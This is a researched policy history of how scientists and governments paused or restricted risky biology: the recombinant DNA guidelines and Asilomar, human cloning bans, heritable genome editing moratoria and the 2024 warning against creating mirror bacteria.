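
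### How NIH relaxed the rules

Experts at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978, NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. Talbot reports that NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. Anyone could propose a change, and the advisory committee voted on it in public after a comment period.

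NIH also gave outsiders a larger role as it loosened the rules. The advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. After 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's committee had to include two members from outside the university to represent the surrounding community.

By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant bacteria, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. This doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because scientists had little data in 1974, but it counts against keeping a complete halt for long. As Fredrickson notes, the forbidden experiments were often the ones that could have shown whether the fears were justified. Graded rules allowed researchers to gather evidence from lower-risk experiments while the riskiest ones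 remained on hold.

Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have extended the guidelines to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. NIH therefore offered companies a voluntary scheme, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees by 1983. Several companies asked permission to grow cultures larger than ten litres, for instance to make human insulin, although no national law required them to ask.

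### Why the pause held

According to Cernea Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025), only a handful of laboratories could do this kind of research in 1975. Boyer and Cohen, two of the people best able to break the pause, had publicly promised to keep it when they signed the letter.

Those laboratories also depended on public money. NIH was a major funder of molecular biology in the United States and supported some laboratories in Europe. A scientist who defied the pause would have had reason to worry about their next grant. Doing the work secretly would have brought little benefit, since scientists earned recognition by publishing first.

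The short duration probably mattered at least as much. The signatories asked for a delay of months and named the meeting where scientists would reconsider it. Most researchers had other experiments to do in the meantime. Watson's impatience after seven months suggests that an open-ended pause would have been much harder to maintain. Scientists also had a political reason to cooperate. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the participants at Asilomar accepted reform because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher.

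### The Cambridge moratorium

Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to letting scientists and their funder settle the matter. Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA, and the city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

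Meanwhile, a panel of residents reviewed the research. According to Cambridge Day, its seven members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury. They included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse and, according to Talbot, a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None had done biological research. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they unanimously recommended in December allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions.

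Mayor Alfred Vellucci still wanted to ban the research completely. In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council rejected his amendment, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and then adopted the panel's proposals. Even Vellucci voted for the final ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. Among other things, the council required each institution to prepare a manual of its procedures.

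NIH could attach its guidelines only to its grants, but the ordinance made them local law. The panel's decision also weakens the argument that ordinary people would have banned what they did not understand. It is a single case, however, and Cambridge Day notes that the scientists in favour of the research had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. Even a total ban would have applied only within the city, leaving Harvard's researchers free to work elsewhere.

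### Who was missing at Asilomar

Some biologists had objected at the conference. In an open letter, members of the activist group Science for the People wrote that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the attendees never formally discussed their letter. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

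Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha develop this criticism in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). They argue that the scientists reduced a broad political question to the risks they knew best, mainly accidental escape from a laboratory. The organisers kept ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda and invited nobody from the developing world. Jasanoff and her colleagues argue that the long fight over genetically modified crops reopened questions that Asilomar had excluded, such as who would own the seeds and what would happen to farmers.

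Two of the omissions, weapons and commerce, look worse in hindsight. The participants did not discuss weapons because an international convention had apparently dealt with them, but the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation were involved in it, according to Cobb. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in 1974. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the public had known about it, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

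The *Summary Statement* includes the ten-litre limit and a warning about large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, so Jasanoff and her co-authors go too far in saying that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never entered the discussion. But the organisers treated scale as a safety problem and left open who should profit, or who should decide when a release had become acceptable.

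In 2008 Berg defended the conference in *Nature*, writing that it had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". The record supports him on safety. His critics reply that he assumes a right to push research to its limits and considers only dangers to health. Addressing these objections at Asilomar would have required a different and probably slower meeting. The participants could agree in four days partly because their question was so narrow. A debate about patents and farming might have left the pause in place for years or caused it to collapse. Berg doubted that such a meeting could succeed again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

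### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited many of the groups missing from the 1975 meeting, including social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities. In an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), campaigners still challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals that might come out of the conference.

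The meeting reached no single conclusion. Over the following three months, participants drafted and endorsed 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One condemned biological weapons, which the first conference had left out, and another dealt with the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Because an entreaty could be included without the endorsement of most participants, none has the standing of the 1975 vote.

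Cobb, who took part, notes that the participants did not debate the genetic modification of human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had explicitly raised the latter. He concludes that no technology is inevitable, and that people should decide whether to develop one, or even invent it, before it becomes a commercial reality.

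## Human cloning: from a funding ban to national laws

Biologists ended their pause on recombinant DNA once they had agreed on safety rules. Such rules could not settle the dispute over human cloning, because many people objected to copying a person or destroying embryos however well the technique worked.

### One technique, two uses

Zoon (2001), an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described to Congress how cloning works. A scientist removes an egg's nucleus, which contains the chromosomes, and places an ordinary body cell next to the egg. An electrical pulse fuses the two, and the egg begins to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. The resulting embryo has the same nuclear DNA as the donor of the body cell.

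In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a womb, and the child would be a later-born twin of the donor. In *research cloning*, a scientist grows the embryo in the laboratory for about a week and then extracts its stem cells, which destroys the embryo. Researchers hoped to turn these cells into replacement tissue that the donor's immune system would not reject.

Hardly anyone in politics defended reproductive cloning. Most scientists and patient groups favoured research cloning, while its opponents objected mainly to creating embryos in order to destroy them. Lawmakers found the two debates hard to separate because both uses begin with a cloned embryo. A ban on making cloned embryos stops both uses, while a ban only on transferring them to a womb allows the research but leaves embryos in laboratories that somebody might later implant.

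### The American response to Dolly

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. On 4 March President Bill Clinton barred federal agencies from funding the cloning of human beings. His *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) explains that earlier restrictions did not cover every agency and did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation.

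The order closed a gap in the rules on federal funding, but it probably stopped no work. Clinton said in his *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) that he knew of no human cloning research that used government money. The order could not bind private laboratories, so he asked them for a voluntary moratorium until his National Bioethics Advisory Commission had reported and the country had debated the subject.

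In June, the commission concluded in *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable "at this time" because the technique was not safe. It wanted Congress to ban such attempts by anyone, publicly funded or not, but only for three to five years. Before the law expired, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethics, and Congress would decide whether to renew the ban. The ban would not cover animal cloning or the copying of DNA.

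Besides safety, the commission discussed harm to a child's sense of individuality and to society's values, and said these concerns might justify a ban in future. But safety was the ground on which its members agreed, and they left the rest as "an open question". Pat Mooney, who ran the campaign group now called ETC Group, was a little unfair to complain that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety.

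Clinton's language was less provisional. In his *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), he said the commission had concluded that cloning a person was dangerous to the child and "morally unacceptable to our society", without the words "at this time". His bill nevertheless kept the idea of a review, to be held after five years.

### Objections that better technique could answer

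The commission's position was a *safety-based refusal*, meaning that safer techniques could in principle remove the reason for it. A *principled refusal* is based on an objection to the act itself, so it would still stand if cloning became as safe as ordinary fertility treatment.

European governments banned human cloning on principle. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It has no review date. The *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) argues that cloning treats people as instruments and lets somebody else determine a person's genetic make-up in advance. It adds that even a future case in which nobody used the cloned child as an instrument would not justify cloning.

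The obvious objection is that identical twins share their genes without any loss of dignity. The Council of Europe answers that twins occur by chance, whereas a cloner deliberately chooses the genes. This addresses the comparison with twins but gives little reason to think that choosing a child's genes is wrong.

The protocol binds only the countries that ratify it. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, 24 have ratified it and nine more have only signed. The United Kingdom and Germany have neither signed nor ratified it. Although the ban is permanent, a country can withdraw from the protocol with a little over three months' notice.

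Two months before the protocol opened for signature, UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) had called reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity and stated that it "shall not be permitted". UNESCO's members adopted it unanimously, but as a moral commitment rather than a legal one.

Some objections fit neither category well. Whether a cloned child would feel less free to form their own identity is a factual question, but better laboratory work would not answer it. Researchers would have to create cloned children and study their lives. Safety raises a similar problem. Animal experiments can reduce the uncertainty, but the first human trial would still put a child at risk without their consent, so calling the technique "safe enough" would be a moral judgement.

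### Why Congress never passed a ban

Members of Congress introduced many bills, and nearly all of them would have banned reproductive cloning. Members disagreed over whether to ban cloning for research as well. The House of Representatives twice passed a bill by Dave Weldon, a Republican, that would have banned the creation of any cloned human embryo, but the Senate never voted on it. The table combines counts from The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a history written by opponents of all human cloning, with those in *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet* and the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Cloning*.

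| Year | Proposal | Research cloning | House vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Greenwood amendment | Allowed | 178–249 | Rejected |
| 2001 | Weldon bill | Banned | 265–162 | No Senate vote |
| 2003 | Weldon bill | Banned | 241–155 | No Senate vote |
| 2007 | DeGette bill | Allowed | 204–213 | Rejected |

Supporters of the full ban argued that nobody could enforce a partial ban once laboratories held cloned embryos (Johnson, 2003, *Human Cloning*). They also objected that a law against implanting the embryos would in effect require scientists to destroy them or keep them frozen forever. Supporters of the research replied that Weldon's bill would deny patients treatments, including those developed abroad, because it also banned importing products made from cloned embryos.

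In 2001, Congressman Brian Kerns tried to avoid the dispute with a bill that would have banned cloning "with the intent of implanting" the result. The bill neither protected research embryos nor required anyone to destroy them. But prosecutors would have had to prove what a scientist intended. Neither side would have got what it most wanted, and each apparently preferred no law to the other side's law.

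Some states passed their own bans. By The New Atlantis' count, seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no law on the subject.

### The FDA's claim

The FDA had meanwhile announced that it already had the power to stop anyone from cloning a child. In its *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998), sent to the committees that review medical research, the agency said researchers needed its permission before trying to clone a child, just as they would before testing a new drug on people. It would refuse permission until they had resolved major safety questions.

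The Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), a US policy group, recalls that senators used the FDA's claim in 1998 as an argument for postponing a law. The claim was less secure than a law would have been. Writing in FDLI Update (2004), the policy analysts Gail Javitt and Kathy Hudson observed that the FDA had "in effect" banned reproductive cloning without ever formally explaining its legal basis. They offered a basis themselves, arguing that cloning resembles gene therapy, which the agency regulates, except that it replaces all of the DNA in the nucleus instead of adding a gene. In answer to the possible objection that the person at risk does not exist when the procedure takes place, they wrote that the FDA has considered harm to future children since the drug thalidomide caused birth defects.

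The FDA can refuse an application only on safety grounds. If animal cloning became reliable and an applicant submitted good evidence of safety, the agency would have no obvious way to refuse, even if most Americans still opposed human cloning. The FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification* page says that the transfer technique "remains legal" in the United States, though researchers cannot use federal money for it.

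### Britain's separate rules for research

Britain banned reproductive cloning and allowed research cloning under licence, which Congress could not do. It did not sign the European protocol in 1998 because it had not signed the convention the protocol belongs to. A health department spokeswoman told Laurance, of The Independent, that British law already prohibited reproductive cloning. Parliament still passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act in 2001, and that year Britain also became the first country to explicitly permit research cloning.

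Britain already licensed research on human embryos, so ministers could extend that system to cloned embryos. In the United States, private companies could experiment on embryos without federal regulation. American supporters of research cloning therefore had to ask opponents to trust safeguards that did not yet exist.

### The President's Council and its four-year moratorium

President George W. Bush appointed a new panel, the President's Council on Bioethics, which published *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* in 2002. Of its 18 members, 17 took a position, and all 17 wanted a permanent ban on cloning children. Considering research cloning by itself, seven would have permitted it, seven would have banned it and three wanted a moratorium.

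When the members then chose a policy, ten supported a four-year moratorium on research cloning and seven supported allowing it under regulation. Only three had favoured a moratorium on the merits, so most of the ten evidently accepted it as a compromise. Bush had wanted a permanent ban on research cloning too, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*.

The moratorium would have covered private companies as well as federally funded laboratories, and would have lapsed after four years unless Congress acted. The majority hoped that scientists would use the time to test the idea in animals and look for alternatives. It also argued that supporters of the research would have little incentive to help design regulation if they could proceed without it.

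The minority answered that animal experiments could never show how useful cloned human embryos were for studying human disease, so a moratorium meant to allow time for evidence would delay that evidence. The minority proposed that a regulator license the research, track every cloned embryo and forbid anyone to grow one beyond 14 days.

The minority had the better argument about evidence. Four years of data also could not have refuted the members who thought it wrong to destroy an embryo. A moratorium could address their objection only if scientists found a way to avoid using embryos, which they later largely did by reprogramming adult cells into stem cells. In July 2026 the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he had only had some of his cells reprogrammed in this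 way.

Congress adopted neither proposal.

### The United Nations declaration of 2005

The same dispute defeated an international treaty. UN members agreed on banning reproductive cloning, and a treaty proposed in 2001 would have done so, but the United States led a competing proposal to ban research cloning as well. Members gave up on a treaty in November 2004 and decided to write a non-binding declaration instead, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

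The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks states to outlaw all types of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. The wording can mean either that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, or that states should prohibit only the forms that are. Bush welcomed the result as a strong vote against creating life in order to destroy it. Britain voted against the declaration and said it would make no difference to British research.

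The British health secretary, John Reid, blamed a small group of countries for refusing to let others decide for themselves about research. Supporters of the wider ban could say that Britain also rejected a text that condemned reproductive cloning. The members ended up without a binding rule against reproductive cloning, even though they agreed in opposing it.

### Why there is no verified cloned child

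Several people have said that they would clone a child or that they had done so. Severino Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic in Rome, claimed three pregnancies in 2002. That December, Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raelian sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl. Neither produced proof. A secret success is possible, but both claimants wanted publicity and could have settled the matter with a genetic test.

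Law partly explains the absence of confirmed cloned babies. By 2005, more than thirty countries had banned all human cloning, and others had banned only reproductive cloning. According to Johnson, the FDA investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia in 2001, and it closed soon afterwards. But some countries had no ban, so a determined group could have looked for one of them. Clonaid said the baby it claimed to have cloned was born outside the United States.

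Technical difficulty and danger explain more, at least in the early years. Zoon counted 276 failed attempts before Dolly and reported abnormal offspring and risks to the mothers in later animal cloning. When the Massachusetts company Advanced Cell Technology transferred nuclei into 19 human eggs in 2001, none of the embryos grew beyond six cells. A clinic trying to produce a child would have needed many eggs and willing women, and would have expected miscarriages.

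In 2013, researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, so the difficulty of making embryos became a weaker explanation for why no one had cloned a baby. Oregon had no law against cloning for research or reproduction. The risks of pregnancy, the FDA's warning and the disapproval of other doctors remained.

That disapproval began early, when the 1997 commission asked professional societies to declare any attempt to clone a child irresponsible and unprofessional. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine later reminded its members that the FDA claimed authority over cloning. Skilled laboratories worked openly on research cloning, while the people announcing cloned babies were mostly outside mainstream science. This fits the idea that professional norms kept expertise away from people willing to use it to clone a child, but doesn't prove it, because scientists who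 feared harming a child or losing their licence would have behaved the same way.

Demand is the hardest cause to measure. A few people may have wanted the procedure, since Clonaid said two of its clients were carrying clones of children who had died, and Antinori had hoped to help infertile couples. But most infertile couples had other options, and nobody can tell how many would choose cloning if it were safe and legal.

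Danger probably did the most to prevent human cloning, since it also justified the FDA's refusal and much of the professional disapproval. The other causes would be easier to judge if cloning became reliable in other primates. If clinics in countries without a ban still did not offer human cloning, low demand or professional norms would be more likely explanations. If clinics began to offer it, countries with bans based on principle would for the first time have to prevent something that people could do safely.

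## Heritable genome editing and mirror life: calls not to proceed

Nobody has verifiably cloned a child, but in 2018 a scientist announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became children. Ethics committees and other scientists had been asking people since 2015 not to try this.

Genome editing changes a living cell's DNA at a chosen point. With CRISPR, the best-known tool, a short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or insert a new sequence that the scientist supplied.

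In *somatic* editing, a doctor changes cells that play no part in reproduction. For example, a doctor may edit the blood-forming cells of a patient with sickle-cell disease, and the patient's children will not inherit the change. In *heritable* or *germline* editing, a scientist changes an embryo, an egg or a sperm. The resulting child may pass the change on to descendants, who did not agree to the risk.

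### From the statements of 2015 to the first edited children

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee praised gene therapy in October 2015 but called for a halt to germline editing, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). The committee would accept changes to the genome only "without enacting modifications for descendants" (quoted in UN News, 2015). It objected to heritable changes on principle, as European opponents of cloning had, arguing that they would threaten the equal dignity of human beings and "renew eugenics".

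In December the organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing agreed unanimously that it was "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children without knowing that it was safe, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). They also wanted broad agreement in society about any proposed use. But they had no power over a scientist who went ahead.

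At the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing, in 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui said that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025). According to Science History Institute's *The CRISPR Babies* (2025), people asked what unmet medical need justified this. There was no good answer, because doctors already had ways to keep a parent's HIV from infecting a child.

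A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. After his release he told NPR that the twins were healthy toddlers but declined to answer more detailed questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025). Outsiders therefore still cannot judge how well the editing worked. The prison sentence may deter others, but it came after the births, and nobody can remove an edited gene from a child.

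### A five-year moratorium or a regulated path

In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, March 2019), 18 scientists and ethicists asked governments to promise a pause. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 request to pause recombinant DNA research.

The scientists who called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing proposed that no country allow anyone to make a child this way for a fixed period. They thought five years "might be appropriate". Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody started a pregnancy, and governments would use the time to agree on an international framework. After that, each country could decide for itself whether to allow the practice, but only in public and only if certain conditions were met. European Scientist's *Scientists call for a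 moratorium on heritable gene editing* lists two conditions, a compelling clinical case and, regardless of anything else, a consensus in society. The group preferred voluntary national pledges to a treaty. This was realistic because UN members had failed to agree on a cloning treaty even though they all opposed cloning a child.

A country could not have gone ahead just because the five-year moratorium had ended. The consensus condition is harder to apply, because a government could claim consensus after one favourable opinion poll and an opponent could deny it as long as anyone objected.

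Others preferred to work out how heritable editing could be used under regulation. The organisers of the 2018 summit condemned He Jiankui's experiment but thought it was time to define what a responsible clinical trial would require. An international commission of scientific academies later proposed starting with serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy child genetically related to both.

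Both groups opposed starting a pregnancy at the time, and both could imagine allowing one later. If the technique became safe, the regulated path would let a trial begin once a regulator accepted the evidence, while Lander's group would still have required a public decision on whether to begin. Supporters of the path could argue that scientists are more likely to wait if they know what conditions must be met. The drawback is that experts who write detailed criteria for a first use have largely accepted that it will happen.

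The World Health Organization (WHO) also focused on oversight. In 2021 its expert committee recommended, among other measures, an international registry of genome-editing research and a way to report illegal or unsafe work. A reporting system might have exposed He's project before the twins were born, but only if someone who knew about it had reported it.

### The American budget rider and other national laws

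In the United States, the main obstacle to heritable editing is a *rider*, a condition that Congress attaches to the FDA's budget. It forbids the agency to spend money on considering applications for trials that involve embryos with an intentional heritable change. Because no such trial can start without the FDA's permission, the rider effectively bans them.

Unlike the FDA's safety-based barrier to cloning, the rider would block an application even with excellent evidence of safety. It also prevents the agency from using an application to explain what evidence would be good enough. It does not stop private laboratories from editing embryos for research. Because the rider is part of a budget, Congress has to keep renewing it, and opponents only need to keep it out of the next budget rather than win a majority to repeal it, as they would with an ordinary law. NPR (2025) reported that some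 observers thought the US rules could change, given the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and its support for fertility treatment.

Most countries ban germline editing, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. The European convention to which the cloning protocol belongs also forbids interventions meant to change the genome of a person's descendants. As with cloning, a clinic would need only one country without a ban, so the number of countries with bans is a poor measure of how well the practice is contained.

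### The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025

On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a 10-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, twice as long as the pause Lander's group had suggested. The alliance announced the call in *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, said that scientists lacked the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years".

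The three organisations wanted stronger laws. They also wanted to deny money and academic rewards to researchers who did unsanctioned work, and to restrict their access to equipment and materials. Universities, funders and suppliers could apply those measures even in a country without a ban. The declaration has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes.

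The alliance has more than 400 members, including companies that develop somatic treatments. Its declaration warned that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the credibility of all genomic medicine. The companies therefore had a commercial reason to ask for restraint, since a scandal would hurt them even if they weren't involved. This interest doesn't make their safety argument wrong, and it may make them more reliable supporters of a pause than companies that would have to give up their own product.

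In August 2026, Smith and Hunt restated the case for a moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. They argued that there is little medical need, that safety is unproven, and that the ethical and political questions remain open. One danger they mention is *mosaicism*, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. A laboratory that tests a few cells could then get a reassuring result even if other cells are unedited or damaged. Smith and Hunt want the moratorium to last at least ten years, and until there is a robust framework for governing the technology.

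Recent experiments support their doubts about safety. In June 2026 ISCT listed a news report that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, had corrected some mutations in human embryos and created others. The same month, the bioethicist Megan Allyse questioned how an embryo-editing study had got past the usual layers of ethical review, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Medicine's Megan Allyse discusses ethics of embryo-editing research* (2026).

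### Companies that want to edit embryos

About two months after the call for a moratorium, the start-up later known as Manhattan Genomics became the first company to announce publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. Its founder, Cathy Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, told NPR that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Undark (2026) names two other start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, that were considering using edited embryos in pregnancies.

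The three organisations answered in November 2025 by repeating their position. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they rejected the claim that "the technology is ready" and asked for enforceable global rules.

Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, apparently for reasons unrelated to the moratorium. Undark reports that Tie blamed a conflict between the founders. She then launched Origin Genomics, which says it will correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases, work only in the United States and submit its research to an independent ethics board. In September the company was testing its method on cells in New York and hoped to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*. None of this requires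 the FDA's permission, so the company can do years of work before the rider stops it.

Tie has also suggested using several states' "Right to Try" laws to get round the federal rules, according to a critical account by the Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). Legislators wrote these laws mainly for seriously ill patients who want drugs that regulators have not yet approved. A court is unlikely to extend them to an embryo, particularly when the same couple could often have a healthy child by testing several embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

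Scientists may be less united than the declarations suggest. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in 2026, a reporter described hearing from scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach to embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so. One who did speak argued that it is more humane to cure a disease earlier than later. A few private remarks don't show how many scientists agree, but they suggest that professional disapproval, which probably helped to prevent human cloning, could weaken in the case of embryo editing.

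### Mirror life and the warning of December 2024

Scientists have already edited embryos, so a moratorium on heritable genome editing can only stop people from using an existing technique. Nobody has ever made mirror life, and some of the people asking that it never be made had hoped to create it themselves.

Many molecules in living things are *chiral*, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make reversed versions of some of these molecules, which last longer in the body and could be useful as drugs. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one, because evolution works in small steps and every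 molecule would have to be reversed at once.

Governments had funded early work toward mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to researchers who wanted to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chinese and European funders supported related projects, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026).

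In December 2024, 38 scientists asked everyone to give up the goal of creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Most of them had at first doubted that such bacteria could pose a major risk. They argue that the immune system would probably respond weakly to mirror bacteria, because it recognises bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria that got in the same way might keep multiplying until they killed the host. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could find enough food, because some common nutrients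 are identical to their mirror images. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Adamala and colleagues considered containing mirror bacteria by weakening them, the method adopted at Asilomar, and rejected it. The bacteria might evolve to survive without the laboratory nutrient they depended on, staff might make mistakes, and once a weakened version existed, somebody else could fairly easily engineer the weakness away. They also saw little to gain from the risk, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without mirror bacteria.

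They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not pose extraordinary dangers. Like a safety case, this puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, but the evidence must come before the organism exists. The table shows how they would treat different kinds of research.

| Work | What Adamala and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
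| Creating any mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards | Do not permit or fund it |
| Making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell | Prevent it |
| Buying the components of mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring sales |
| Making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine | No new restrictions |
| Building synthetic cells with ordinary molecules | Continue most of it |

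### Where to draw the line

The two middle rows matter because a ban on the finished organism alone would allow a laboratory to complete every step but the last. The most disputed step is making a mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version could make reversed proteins in large quantities. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should make one, while others want to use it to make drugs in test tubes, without living cells. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland that he was against making one, but could accept that use if nobody ever went on to put the ribosome in a cell. However, the people who make the ribosome cannot guarantee what others will do with the method.

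Better evidence could change where the line should be. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the immune system would fail to detect them. Some of the sugars the immune system uses to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones vary in handedness between species. Researchers can test this with isolated mirror molecules, whereas the pause on recombinant DNA delayed some of the most informative experiments.

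### Responses to the warning

Few scientists have defended the creation of mirror organisms. Gizmodo's *Scientists gather to confront the doomsday risks of mirror life* (2025) reports that before a conference in Manchester in September 2025, the synthetic biologist John Glass said "pretty much everybody agrees" such cells would be bad, though others stressed the benefits of related research. Several American funders have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life. The British research funder UKRI did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. One of the entreaties from the 2025 Asilomar meeting opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which had opposed germline editing ten years earlier, recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

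As of February 2026 there was no such moratorium, which disappointed Fady, who considered a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life "a simple ask". In July, Ireland (2026) wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism. Researchers have given up very little so far by holding back, because nobody could have built one anyway. In November, Glickstein (2026) still estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it would take ten to thirty years before building one was possible.

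Some people would rather develop the rules as the science advances. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting of more than 125 people who discussed how governance could evolve alongside the research, instead of whether the research should happen. At a debate in Geneva in June 2026, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that much of the campaign against mirror life has links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk, and raises the question of whose views are missing. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the people who wrote the 2024 warning organise meetings, helped pay for the meeting of more than 125 people. It also provides staff for a group that is drafting policy recommendations,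 according to Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. These ties are a reason to want independent tests of the risk, though the policy group's leaders include the presidents of the European Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute.

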